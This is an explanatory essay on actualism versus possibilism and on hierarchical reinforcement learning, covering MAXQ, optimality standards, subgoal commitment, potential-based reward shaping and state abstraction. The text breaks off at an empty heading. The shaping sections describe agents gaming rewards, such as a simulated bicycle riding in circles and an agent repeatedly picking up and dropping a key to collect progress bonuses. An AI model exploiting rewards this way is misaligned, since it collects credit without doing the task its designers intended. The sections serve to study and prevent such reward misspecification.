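Asking what one will do later raises a problem when one will do something worse than one could. A student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper he will soon present at a job interview. If the professor agrees and writes them, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will find a less helpful reader and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes them, he will get no job at all. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will put them off until it is too late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed another version in 1986.

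Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0.

| First step | Value with the best continuation | Value with the continuation that will follow |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 6 | 6 |

*Possibilists* judge a step by the best course of action that includes it, so they think the professor ought to agree, while *actualists* judge it by what would happen if she took it, so they think she ought to decline. Both sides accept that she can write the comments and that she won't. The conflict arises from the premise that an agent can treat her own future failure as a fact to plan around even though she could avoid it. In reinforcement learning terms, the possibilist uses V\*, which assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, and the actualist uses the value function of the policy the professor will actually follow.

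Participants in the debate usually assume that there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. If she would instead write the comments with probability r after agreeing, an actualist who goes by expected value would value agreeing at 10r, so she should agree only if r is above 0.6. Under possibilism, she should agree however small r is, as long as she is able to write them.

The most serious objection to possibilism is that doing what it requires can bring about the worst outcome. Under possibilism, the professor should agree even if a missed deadline would ruin the student's life. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and a conditional duty to decline if she is not going to write them. They can also accept that a friend who knows her habits should advise her to decline. Fred Feldman compared this to dealing with a child who always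 does the opposite of what he is told, where the best advice may be false. These replies are consistent, but in making them possibilists concede that someone who wants to help the student has to consider what the professor will actually do.

The same question arises when nobody else's interests are involved. Christopher Woodard imagined someone who would be best off buying a plane ticket and flying, but who is afraid of flying and would not board the plane. Possibilism seems to recommend buying a ticket that will go to waste.

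Actualism seems to let people escape their duties by being disposed to neglect them. It implies that if the professor would fail to help, she has no duty to help, even if she would fail only because she intends to. The objection is stronger when the recommended step is terrible. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could avoid killing anyone on either day. According to actualism, he ought to kill one person today.

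Jackson and Pargetter tried to avoid this by making duties depend on which options are being considered. The professor ought to agree and write the comments if the options are complete courses of action, but she ought to decline if the options are just agreeing or declining today. She cannot do both, and they have to give up the principle that someone who ought to do A and B ought to do A. They describe her situation well, but they do not tell her which instruction to act on today.

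According to *securitism*, what the professor should do depends on what she can secure now. Smith suggested that an agent can perform a later act, in the relevant sense, only if she would do it if she now wanted to. If the professor could ensure that she writes the comments by resolving today to do so, her procrastination is no excuse, and she should agree. If no present resolution would make her write them, she should decline. Securitism removes some of the easy excuses that actualism allows, but it still implies that the murderer should kill one person if nothing he could resolve today would stop him from killing ten tomorrow.

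Timmerman and Yishai Cohen prefer to keep two standards. In their practical sense of "ought", which takes people's failings into account, someone may ought to do something wrong now to prevent a worse act later. They add that ethicists have yet to work out which view is correct. Securitism has an advantage for choosing the next step because it treats a future failure as fixed only if the agent cannot prevent it now. The possibilist standard remains useful for measuring the value lost through the failure. In the professor's case the loss is 4, the difference between the best she could do and the best she can bring about by declining.

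### Continuation values and later choices

The continuation value of a step depends on later choices as well as on the situation in which the step ends. The professor's promise is worth 10 if she will keep it and 0 if she won't, although her situation on the day she makes it is the same in both cases. An agent valuing such a step therefore has to specify who will make the later choices and how. If it assumes a more capable or diligent successor than it will have, it will value the step too highly, as would a learning program that wrongly assumed it would control future actions.

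An agent also has to decide which of its other choices to hold fixed while it compares its options. If the driver holds his probability of continuing at the other exit at 2/3, he is indifferent, but if he changes it along with the probability at his current exit, he wants to leave the plan. Eve takes each piece because she holds her choices about all the others fixed, and a binding commitment saves her by making those choices part of her present one. The agent should let a later choice vary only as far as the present decision affects it. The driver can vary his choices at both exits together when he plans in the bar, because one decision settles both, but he may no longer have that control once he is at an exit.

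## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and its two standards of optimality

Continuation values are harder to assign when subtasks contain smaller subtasks, because the value of finishing a subtask depends on what the agent does at every level above it. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* deals with this case. A program that learns a long task in one piece has to carry information about the final reward back through all the steps that led to it. Dividing the task shortens those sequences of steps and lets the program reuse what it learns.

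*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) illustrates this with a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. The program receives a reward of −1 for each action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The task divides naturally into getting the passenger and delivering them. Both parts involve driving to a marked square, so the program needs to learn that skill only once.

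### Ways to define a subtask

Three methods from the late 1990s differ in how much the program has to learn. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed *options*. An option is a complete policy with a rule for when to stop, such as a fixed route to the red square. In the simplest version, the programmer supplies the options and the program learns when to use each one.

Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell's *hierarchies of abstract machines* are small programs that fix some steps and leave others for the agent to learn. Parr tested them in a maze of hallways and intersections with obstacles. One machine moved the agent in a given direction until it met a wall, then along the wall to its end. The agent had to learn which hallway to take and which way to go around the obstacles.

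In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, the programmer specifies when a subtask ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and how desirable each possible ending is. The program then learns the policy. Dietterich calls the numbers that rank the endings *pseudo-rewards*, because they guide choices inside the subtask but do not count toward the overall objective.

Newer systems learn more of the hierarchy for themselves. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) describes two common frameworks. In option-based methods such as Option-Critic (2017), the program learns both what each option does and when it stops. In goal-based methods, a higher level picks a situation to reach and a lower level learns how to reach it. Mainstream methods of both kinds have only two levels. When it finishes, an option may receive the value that its final situation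 has for the level above, while a goal-based subtask may receive only its own rewards.

### Global, hierarchical and recursive optimality

A policy is *globally optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. It is *hierarchically optimal* if it has the highest expected total reward among the policies the hierarchy allows. A hierarchy rules out some policies because each subtask can use only the actions assigned to it and, once started, runs until it ends. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own criterion, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it calls. In MAXQ, this criterion is the actual reward during the subtask plus a pseudo-reward that depends on how the subtask ends.

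Suppose a robot must leave a room to reach a goal outside. The upper exit is 3 steps away and the lower exit is 5, but the goal is 8 steps beyond the upper exit and only 2 beyond the lower. The robot could also climb through a window, but the programmer did not include climbing among the actions for leaving the room.

| Route | Steps to leave | Steps afterwards | Total | Optimal in which sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
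| Upper exit | 3 | 8 | 11 | Recursively, if the criterion is to leave quickly |
| Lower exit | 5 | 2 | 7 | Hierarchically |
| Window | 4 | 1 | 5 | Globally |

A robot that tries to leave the room quickly takes 11 steps in total, although it makes no mistake in either part of the trip. The programmer can correct the local choice by adding the remaining distance from each exit to the number of steps needed to reach that exit, so that the robot compares 3 + 8 with 5 + 2. Adding 6 and 0 instead of 8 and 2 would work equally well, because only the difference between the two added numbers matters.

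However, the same charges work from everywhere in the room only if the difference between them is right. With charges of 3 for the upper exit and 0 for the lower, the robot would still choose correctly from its present position. But from a square 1 step from the upper exit and 5 from the lower, it would compare 1 + 3 = 4 with 5 + 0 = 5 and take the upper exit, for a total of 9 steps instead of 7.

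Dietterich gives the example of a maze with two rooms, in which the goal is 2 steps from the upper door and 6 from the lower. A robot that heads for the nearest door takes an unnecessarily long route whenever the lower door is nearer by fewer than four steps. Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower make its policy globally optimal. Dietterich says earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one final state, which left no choice of exit.

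Zhao and Gowayyed (2016) point out in *Algorithms for Batch Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a recursively optimal policy can be arbitrarily worse than a hierarchically optimal one. If the goal were 1,000 steps beyond the upper exit, a robot that optimized only for leaving quickly would still take that exit.

The robot may even fail to reach the goal at all. Dietterich imagines that the robot in his maze can also move left, and that the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. Under this seemingly natural definition, the robot leaves from most squares because a door is nearer than the goal. Its subtask in the left-hand room is to leave again, so it goes back and forth forever. Counting the right-hand subtask as successful only when the robot reaches the goal solves the problem.

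Dietterich had to take similar care when he applied MAXQ to Parr's maze. The easiest way to leave a hallway was to step back into the intersection the agent had just come from, so he had to specify that the agent should reach a different intersection. Parr and Russell's method needed no such instruction because it evaluates each choice by its effect on the whole task.

### Why Dietterich settled for the weakest standard

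Dietterich aimed for recursive optimality because it allows a program to solve a subtask without reference to the larger task. A policy for leaving a room quickly does not depend on where the goal is, so the program can learn it once and use it for any goal. A hierarchically optimal policy has to take the goal into account, because the best route through the room depends on it.

Ignoring the context also lets the program leave out many details of the situation. In the taxi task, a program without a hierarchy has to store 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. MAXQ needs 14,000 values if every subtask tracks every detail, but only 632 if each tracks only the details it needs. The subtask of driving to a marked square, for example, does not need to track whether the passenger is in the taxi.

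These savings depend on the task. In Parr's maze, almost nothing could be left out, and MAXQ stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for a program without a hierarchy and 4,300 for Parr's method. MAXQ still learned about ten times as fast as the program without a hierarchy.

Zhao and Gowayyed showed that a program can learn recursively optimal policies from a fixed set of records, without acting while it learns. They recorded a taxi that chose its actions at random, then trained a program on up to 60,000 of these records with each of three hierarchies. All three eventually performed about as well as a program without a hierarchy, and the one they examined most closely did better with little data. One hierarchy learned more slowly because it mixed moves that carried a small penalty with risky attempts to pick up or drop off the passenger.

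The taxi task does little to test the weakness of recursive optimality, because each drive ends at one particular square and the program never has to choose between a near exit and one that is better for the whole task. Good results on this task therefore do not show that a program can safely ignore the context when a subtask can end in several ways.

### What the stored values can represent

MAXQ divides the value of a choice into two parts. If the agent is working on subtask i in state s and considers starting a, which may be a single action or a smaller subtask, the value is

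Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs. C(i, s, a), the *completion function*, is the expected reward from when a ends until i ends. The program divides the expected reward this way at every level.

For instance, suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger and will need 8 more actions after the pickup to deliver them. Moving one square gives a reward of −1 and completes the drive, so the drive has a completion value of 0. Picking up the passenger gives a reward of −1 and completes the subtask of getting them. Delivery then gives a total reward of −8 + 20 = 12. The value of the situation is therefore −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

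In 2002, David Andre and Stuart Russell added a third part, the expected reward after the current subtask has ended. Applied to the robot's first step in the room with two exits, this gives

| First step toward | The step itself | Rest of the way out | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper exit | −1 | −2 | −8 |
| Lower exit | −1 | −4 | −2 |

Inside the room, MAXQ without pseudo-rewards adds only the first two columns and chooses the upper exit, which has a sum of −3, compared with −5 for the lower exit. Andre and Russell's method adds all three columns and chooses the lower exit, because its total is −7 and the upper exit's is −11.

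MAXQ stores information about what happens after the robot leaves the room as the completion value of the whole trip. The program can use this value to decide which subtask to start, but not to choose between exits once the robot is leaving the room. Dietterich proved that MAXQ can represent the value of any policy the hierarchy allows, including the seven-step route, but its learning rule will not find that route unless the pseudo-rewards make it the better choice within the room.

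The third column requires learning more values because it depends on where the goal is. In a room with 20 squares and three possible actions, a program needs 60 values to learn how to leave quickly. If the goal could be in any of 20 places and the best action depends on which, a simple table needs 1,200. Andre and Russell gave conditions under which each of the three parts can leave out different details without losing hierarchical optimality, so the increase is not always this large. Neither method can represent the route through the window, since the hierarchy does not allow it.

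### Finding the right exit values

A programmer who knew the correct value of each exit would already have solved much of the problem. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed in 1995 to start with guesses and improve them. In the room with two exits, the first guess might be that both are worth the same. The program would then choose the upper exit, work out that the goal is 8 steps from there and 2 from the lower exit, and choose the lower exit on the next round. Dietterich reports that Dean and Lin proved this process reaches a hierarchically optimal policy. But the program must solve every subtask again in each round, which may take longer than solving the original problem directly.

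Another solution is to make "reach the upper exit" and "reach the lower exit" separate subtasks. The robot can then learn each without knowing where the goal is, and the level above can add the remaining distance and choose between them. With 20 squares, three actions and 20 possible goals, this takes 120 values for the two subtasks and 40 for the remaining distances, compared with 1,200 for the simple table. But the number of subtasks grows with the number of exits, and the method is less exact if the robot may slip and leave through the wrong one.

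A conflict can arise even when a subtask has only one exit, if the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the exit state is worth 20. The robot can get there in one step that costs 4 or in three steps that cost 1 each. The longer route is better if we count only the costs inside the subtask (−2.71 against −4), but the shorter route is better once we include the value of the exit state (14 against 11.87), because the robot reaches it sooner.

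Guillermo Infante, Anders Jonsson and Vicenç Gómez showed in 2022 that one class of problems allows both reuse and global optimality. In these *linearly solvable* problems, the agent starts from a default pattern of random movement and is penalized for departing from it. Most problems do not have this structure. After a suitable transformation, the values inside a region are a weighted sum of solutions that the program has computed once for each exit, so it can reuse these solutions whatever the exits' values. It reaches the global optimum because the agent acts on the resulting values in every state instead of following a separate policy for each subtask.

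Sutton, Precup and Singh proved a more general guarantee, that an agent with options will eventually find the globally optimal policy if it can also choose single actions directly. But the agent then has to search among all the policies that the hierarchy was supposed to exclude, so the options may not save time and may even slow it down. Liu and Jing mention another guarantee, for hierarchical planning, but it requires too many subtasks to be practical.

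### The loss from commitment

An agent can lose reward by finishing a subtask after a better option has become available, even when its exit values are correct. Dietterich studied this with a "fickle taxi", whose passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 just after the trip begins. A taxi committed to driving to the old destination goes there before it turns around. Its policy can be the best the hierarchy allows and still be worse than the globally optimal policy.

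MAXQ with simplified states reached this hierarchically optimal level after about 40,000 actions, roughly half as many as a program without a hierarchy needed. But the program without a hierarchy kept improving until it reached the global optimum. MAXQ also reached that optimum once Dietterich let the taxi reconsider its subtask after every action.

Dietterich proved that reconsidering in this way never makes a hierarchical policy worse if the stored values are correct. Continuing with the current subtask is always one of the choices, so the agent switches only when it expects to do better. During learning, however, the taxi performed worse for a time when it began to reconsider, because it entered situations it had seldom seen while finishing every subtask.

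Reconsidering can help even when nothing unexpected happens. Leslie Kaelbling's navigation method plans routes from one landmark to the next. In one example on a 10-by-10 grid, the route through the landmarks takes 18 steps, while the shortest path takes 10. The agent avoids much of this detour by choosing a new landmark whenever it enters a new region, so it never visits many of the landmarks it heads toward. When Dietterich tested a MAXQ version of this method, reconsidering shortened trips by about one step on average but still left them about one step longer than the best possible.

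### Execution loss and policy loss

Commitment can also affect what an agent learns to do. Liu and Jing separate this effect from the harm of failing to change course. In their main example, a robot must get around a large obstacle through a corridor on the left or right. It always picks a subgoal exactly five squares away. At the entrance to each corridor, it has a 50% chance of being carried further along.

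On the left, this jump takes the robot one square past its subgoal. A committed robot turns back to reach the subgoal and needs 12 steps for the whole trip, the same as without the jump. A robot that reconsiders keeps going and needs 10, so its average is 11.

The jump on the right covers the whole corridor. If the jump fails, a robot that reconsiders can step back and try again, and it needs 8 steps on average. A committed robot gains nothing from the jump because it returns to a subgoal halfway along the corridor, and it takes 14 steps. A robot that learns while committing to its subgoals therefore learns to go left.

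| Expected steps | Finishes each subgoal | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to choose subgoals it will finish | 12 | 11 |
| Learned to choose subgoals it can abandon | 14 | 8 |

Liu and Jing call the difference between 12 and 11 steps *execution suboptimality*, since the robot could save that step without learning anything new. The difference between 11 and 8 is *policy suboptimality*, which remains because the robot learned the wrong route for an agent that can abandon a subgoal before finishing it. The worst result, 14 steps, comes from giving the better policy to a robot that still finishes every subgoal, so changing only the training can make the robot take more steps.

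In a two-level hierarchy, the four results provably always come in this order, although some may be equal. The proof requires bounded rewards and a minimum probability that the task ends at each step. It also holds the lower-level policies fixed and assumes that the upper level has learned the best policy for its way of working.

With more than two levels, reconsidering is sure to help only if the top level can directly choose everything that the levels below it can choose; otherwise it may do harm. Suppose a middle level has started a subtask that happens to serve the overall objective well. If the decision returns to the top at every step, the top level may have to call the middle level again, and the middle level may now choose something that suits its own criterion better but serves the overall objective less well. Liu and Jing give a counterexample of this general kind.

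Their experiments used Option-Critic in a grid of four rooms, where random events sometimes moved the agent to a neighbouring square or to a random square on the grid. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when the probability of such an event was one third.

| Random event and number of options | Finishes each option | Same policies, but reconsiders | Trained to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
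| Neighbouring square, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Neighbouring square, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Any square, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Any square, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The policies in the first row varied widely, so its averages are imprecise. But the averages fell from left to right in all twelve combinations of event, probability and number of options that Liu and Jing tested. The new training also changed the options, so the last column does not measure policy loss exactly as the theory defines it.

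Results from tests with simulated robots varied more. Letting a goal-based program reconsider raised its success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% in a navigation task with random disturbances. In three other tasks, the gains were 2 to 3 percentage points. In a running task, a final stage of training with reconsideration raised the average score by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, but both gains were small compared with the variation among runs.

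Committing to a subtask is still useful during training. Agents that reconsidered at every step from the beginning did worse in the two settings that Liu and Jing examined most closely. Finishing a subtask can take an agent to places it would rarely reach by choosing each step separately, and it gives the agent complete examples to learn that subtask from. Liu and Jing therefore recommend that the agent finish its subtasks while it gathers experience, but learn the values it would get by reconsidering and act on those values afterwards.

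### Exits as small-world consequences

An exit in a subtask is much like a consequence in one of Savage's small worlds. Jones's convertible was a prize in the small world, even though owning it had uncertain results in the grand world. Similarly, the room subtask ends at the lower exit, although the walk from there may be long or short. A pseudo-reward gives the exit a single value, which doesn't reflect this variation.

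The analogy is informal, but it suggests that a fixed value is safe when the average difference in value between any two exits is the same in every situation the subtask distinguishes, as Savage's condition for a true microcosm would require.

Suppose the goal is always 8 steps from the upper exit. It is 2 steps from the lower exit in dry weather, but 12 in wet weather, when the robot has to go around a flooded yard. Wet and dry weather are equally likely, and the robot can tell which it is from the floor of the room. If the charge for the lower exit is fixed at 7, the average of 2 and 12, the robot compares 3 + 8 with 5 + 7 and always takes the upper exit, for a total of 11 steps. If the charge depended on the weather, the robot could use what it sees on the floor to take the lower exit on dry days, and would need only 9 steps on average.

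In a pseudo-microcosm, distorted probabilities make up for the fixed values. A learning program usually lacks this protection, because it estimates probabilities by counting what happens instead of inferring them from its own choices. If it combines accurate probabilities with fixed exit values, it can make the same mistake as the agent that used P with a fixed worth in the two-event example.

A program that repeats a subtask many times has an advantage over Savage, who could not find a practical test for his condition. Dietterich suggests measuring how much the value of an ending varies among situations that the subtask treats as identical, and adding detail where the variation is large. This test is stricter than Savage's condition requires. If bad weather added 10 steps to the walk from both exits, the value of each exit would vary a great deal, but the robot would still choose correctly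 without considering the weather.

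## Subgoal rewards and simplified states that preserve the best policy

Trainers can make an agent's task easier by rewarding progress along the way or by letting the agent treat different situations as the same. Either change creates a new problem, and the best policy for it may be a poor one for the original. Researchers have proved that some changes never cause this and that others can cause only a limited loss, but each proof has conditions that are easy to violate.

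### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program that has to find a distant goal by chance learns slowly, so they also rewarded it for riding toward the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the part of each lap where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

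Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four squares. Each move left or right gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. Suppose the trainer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, toward the goal.

| Bonus | Move right | Move left | Right and back again |
|---|---|---|---|
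| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for moving right | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 for moving right, −3 for moving left | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, the bicycle gains 1 every time it moves right and back, so it can eventually collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Subtracting reward for the move back removes this gain and restores the loop's original penalty.

### Bonuses that cancel

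Ruling out such loops in general requires the bonuses around every closed loop to add up to zero. Without discounting, this means any two routes between the same two states carry the same total bonus, because each forms a loop with the same return route. We can then pick a starting state and define the *potential* of any other state, Φ(s), as the total bonus for getting there. The bonus for a step from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

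With a discount factor γ, the agent values a bonus less if it comes one step later, so the formula has to multiply the second potential by γ:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

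All the potentials cancel except the first and the last. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

The proof makes the same point with Bellman's equation. Let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q\* gives

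Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is Bellman's equation for the problem with the bonus, so the new value of each action is its old value minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Klassen adds that the value of any other policy also falls by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

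Leaving out γ breaks the guarantee. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can move between a state with potential 0 and another with potential 10. Without γ, the agent gains 10 by moving up and loses 10 one step later by moving back. The later loss is discounted to 9, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip. With γ, it gains 9 and then loses 10, which is again discounted to 9, so it gains nothing from the round trip.

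Ng and colleagues also proved that any added bonus without this form may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the problem. In Klassen's row, for example, a one-sided bonus of 1 would be harmless, because moving right and back would still bring a net penalty of 1, but the same bonus would do damage if the penalty for each move were only 0.1. A trainer therefore needs to know the penalties to be sure that a bonus that does not cancel is safe.

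### What happens when the task ends

If a task ends after finitely many steps, the potential of its last state does not shrink to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires zero potential in every state where the task can end.

This matters for subtasks with several exits, such as the room whose nearer exit put the robot on the longer route to its goal. If both exits have potential zero, potential-based bonuses inside the room may help the robot learn faster, but it will still learn to take the nearer exit, because the bonuses preserve the best policy for the subtask's own criterion. Such bonuses therefore cannot turn a recursively optimal policy into one that is best for the whole task. The robot's choice could change only if the two exits had different potentials, which would then act as Dietterich's pseudo-rewards do.

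The most helpful potential is V\*, the optimal value of each state. With this potential, the reward and bonus for the best action average zero, and those for any worse action average less than zero, so the agent need only look one step ahead. The trainer rarely knows V\*, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, Ng and colleagues used

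Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps required. If t is 50, each completed subgoal raises the potential by 10.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential is in effect a first guess, which experience can correct. But a bad guess can make learning much slower, and the theorem does not establish how long the correction will take.

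### Progress scores from language models

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores how close each state is to completing the current one. The score serves as a potential, so that errors in it will not change the best policy. This protection would be useful because the model's plans are often poor. On 20 small grid tasks, they covered an average of 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written solutions and contained 5.3 unnecessary ones. In a three-state problem, the best policy stayed the same under four potentials, including a deliberately misleading one up to 20 times as large as the main reward.

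But the bonuses in their formula cancel only while the subgoal stays the same. For a subgoal g, the bonus is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). If the planner switches subgoals, the last step added the state's score under the old subgoal, but the next step subtracts its score under the new one.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent has to get a key and then open a door. Holding the key scores 1 for the first subgoal and 0.2 for the second, and not holding it scores 0 for both. Picking up the key earns a reward of 0.9. The planner then switches to the door subgoal and the agent drops the key, for a reward of −0.2, or −0.18 after one step of discounting. The agent has gained 0.72 overall and can repeat the cycle if the planner makes the key the subgoal again, as the bicycle repeated its laps. Hounwanou and colleagues state that their guarantee holds however the planner switches subgoals, but their numerical test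 did not include a switch.

The problem is solved by using the new subgoal in the first term, which gives γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). Picking up the key then earns 0.18, and dropping it cancels this exactly. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, where each step also has to subtract the potential that the previous step added.

Other recent systems give up the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses rewards written by a language model and acknowledges that they may change the best policy. Even a one-time bonus may do this. For example, a bonus of 3 for passing a landmark outweighs the 2 points of reward an agent loses by taking a detour to reach it. A bonus for every step can give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

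*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, also relaxes the guarantee, on the grounds that the true potentials are unknown in such complex environments. But the theorem holds for any bounded potential, however inaccurate, though an inaccurate one will probably help less. The harder requirement is to score states consistently and subtract each state's score when the agent leaves it. A developer who skips this may still get a better agent, but has to check that it is completing tasks and not just collecting progress rewards.

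### Which situations an agent can treat as the same

Merging states leaves the rewards unchanged but hides some of the differences between situations. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman divided methods of merging into five classes, according to what the merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises what each class guarantees for planning and for *Q-learning*, a standard method that adjusts its estimates of Q\* after every step.

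| What merged states must share | Is the best plan for the merged problem optimal in the original? | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward and the chances of what comes next, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the value estimates may not settle |
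| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The strictest condition, in the first row, is *bisimulation*. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it as requiring every action to earn the same immediate reward in both states and to lead to each merged group of states with the same probability, though the individual next states can differ within a group.

Walsh and colleagues show how much the looser conditions can reduce the number of states an agent must distinguish. Their agent crosses a grid, and at any square it can also change a colour setting or advance a counter, neither of which helps it. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. An agent that preserves the value of every action must therefore keep track of the colour, but one that preserves only the best action and its value can ignore both colour and counter. With ten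 settings of each, the first agent distinguishes 10 states per square instead of 100, and the second distinguishes only one.

Preserving only the best action can fail even in a tiny problem. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example in which an agent makes two choices. The first choice takes it to one of two states, here called P and Q.

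| First choice | Reward now | Next state | Reward for "left" there | Reward for "right" there | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | P | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | Q | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Going left is a best action in both P and Q, so this condition allows the agent to merge them. A and B then seem to lead to the same state, and B gives 1 more in immediate reward, so the agent chooses B and ends up with a total of 2 instead of 3. The merged description can still express the best policy, A followed by left, but ordinary planning in the merged problem won't find it. The traveller would make a similar mistake by merging "landed in time for the train" with "landed too late" because the next step in both cases is to get off the plane.

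Savage's condition for a microcosm allowed all the prizes to gain or lose value together, since Jones could not affect which lottery numbers came up. Here the agent's first choice determines whether it reaches P or Q, so it also needs to know how good each state is overall.

Jong and Stone solve this by ignoring details only inside a subtask. When the subtask ends, the agent receives a pseudo-reward equal to its current estimate of the final state's value. It makes its higher-level choices with all the details available. If the simplification is harmful in some situation, the agent can learn not to use that subtask there. They tested a way to find details that can be safely ignored, using a version of Dietterich's taxi task. After 25 training runs of about 75,000 steps each, a statistical test indicated that the taxi could ignore the passenger's destination while driving to pick the passenger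 up. Once the passenger was aboard, the destination mattered on all but four squares, where driving north was always best.

Finding which details to ignore can take more work than it saves. An agent generally has to solve the original problem before it can merge states by their optimal values. Walsh and colleagues suggest solving a sample of problems, merging their states this way, and applying the result to new problems of the same kind. They keep any detail that mattered in at least one sample problem, but a small sample may still miss a detail that matters later.

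An agent with an accurate model of the problem can check for bisimulation without solving the problem, but few states satisfy such a strict condition. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) develops a less strict condition for hierarchical reinforcement learning and proves that a simplified problem can meet it even when the merged states are not bisimilar.

### When merged states are only similar

States in realistic problems are seldom exactly equivalent. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved limits on the loss from merging states that are close enough. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent merges two states only if the optimal values of each action in them differ by at most ε. If it then follows the best policy for the merged problem, its loss from any starting state is at most

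2ε / (1 − γ)²

The loss at a state is the difference between its optimal value in the original problem and the value the agent achieves from it. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from planning, because small differences between merged states can build up over time and shift the estimated value of an action by as much as ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate one action by this much and underrate another by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to twice that amount. The other factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the agent may make such a mistake at every step.

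With ε = 0.01, the limit grows as follows:

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), in steps | Highest possible value | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Doubling the horizon quadruples the limit. At γ = 0.98 the limit is no longer useful, because no agent can lose more than the highest possible value. To keep the limit at 1% of that value, ε can be at most 0.0005 for a horizon of 10 steps and 0.00005 for a horizon of 100. These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

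Merging states because their rewards and transition probabilities are similar has a weaker guarantee, even though the exact version of this condition is the strictest. The limit becomes 2ε[1 + γ(N − 1)] / (1 − γ)³, where N is the number of original states. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is about 1,802, far above the highest possible value of 10. The limit is this large because an action can lead to many states, and errors of up to 0.01 in each probability add up.

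### What a language-model agent needs to remember

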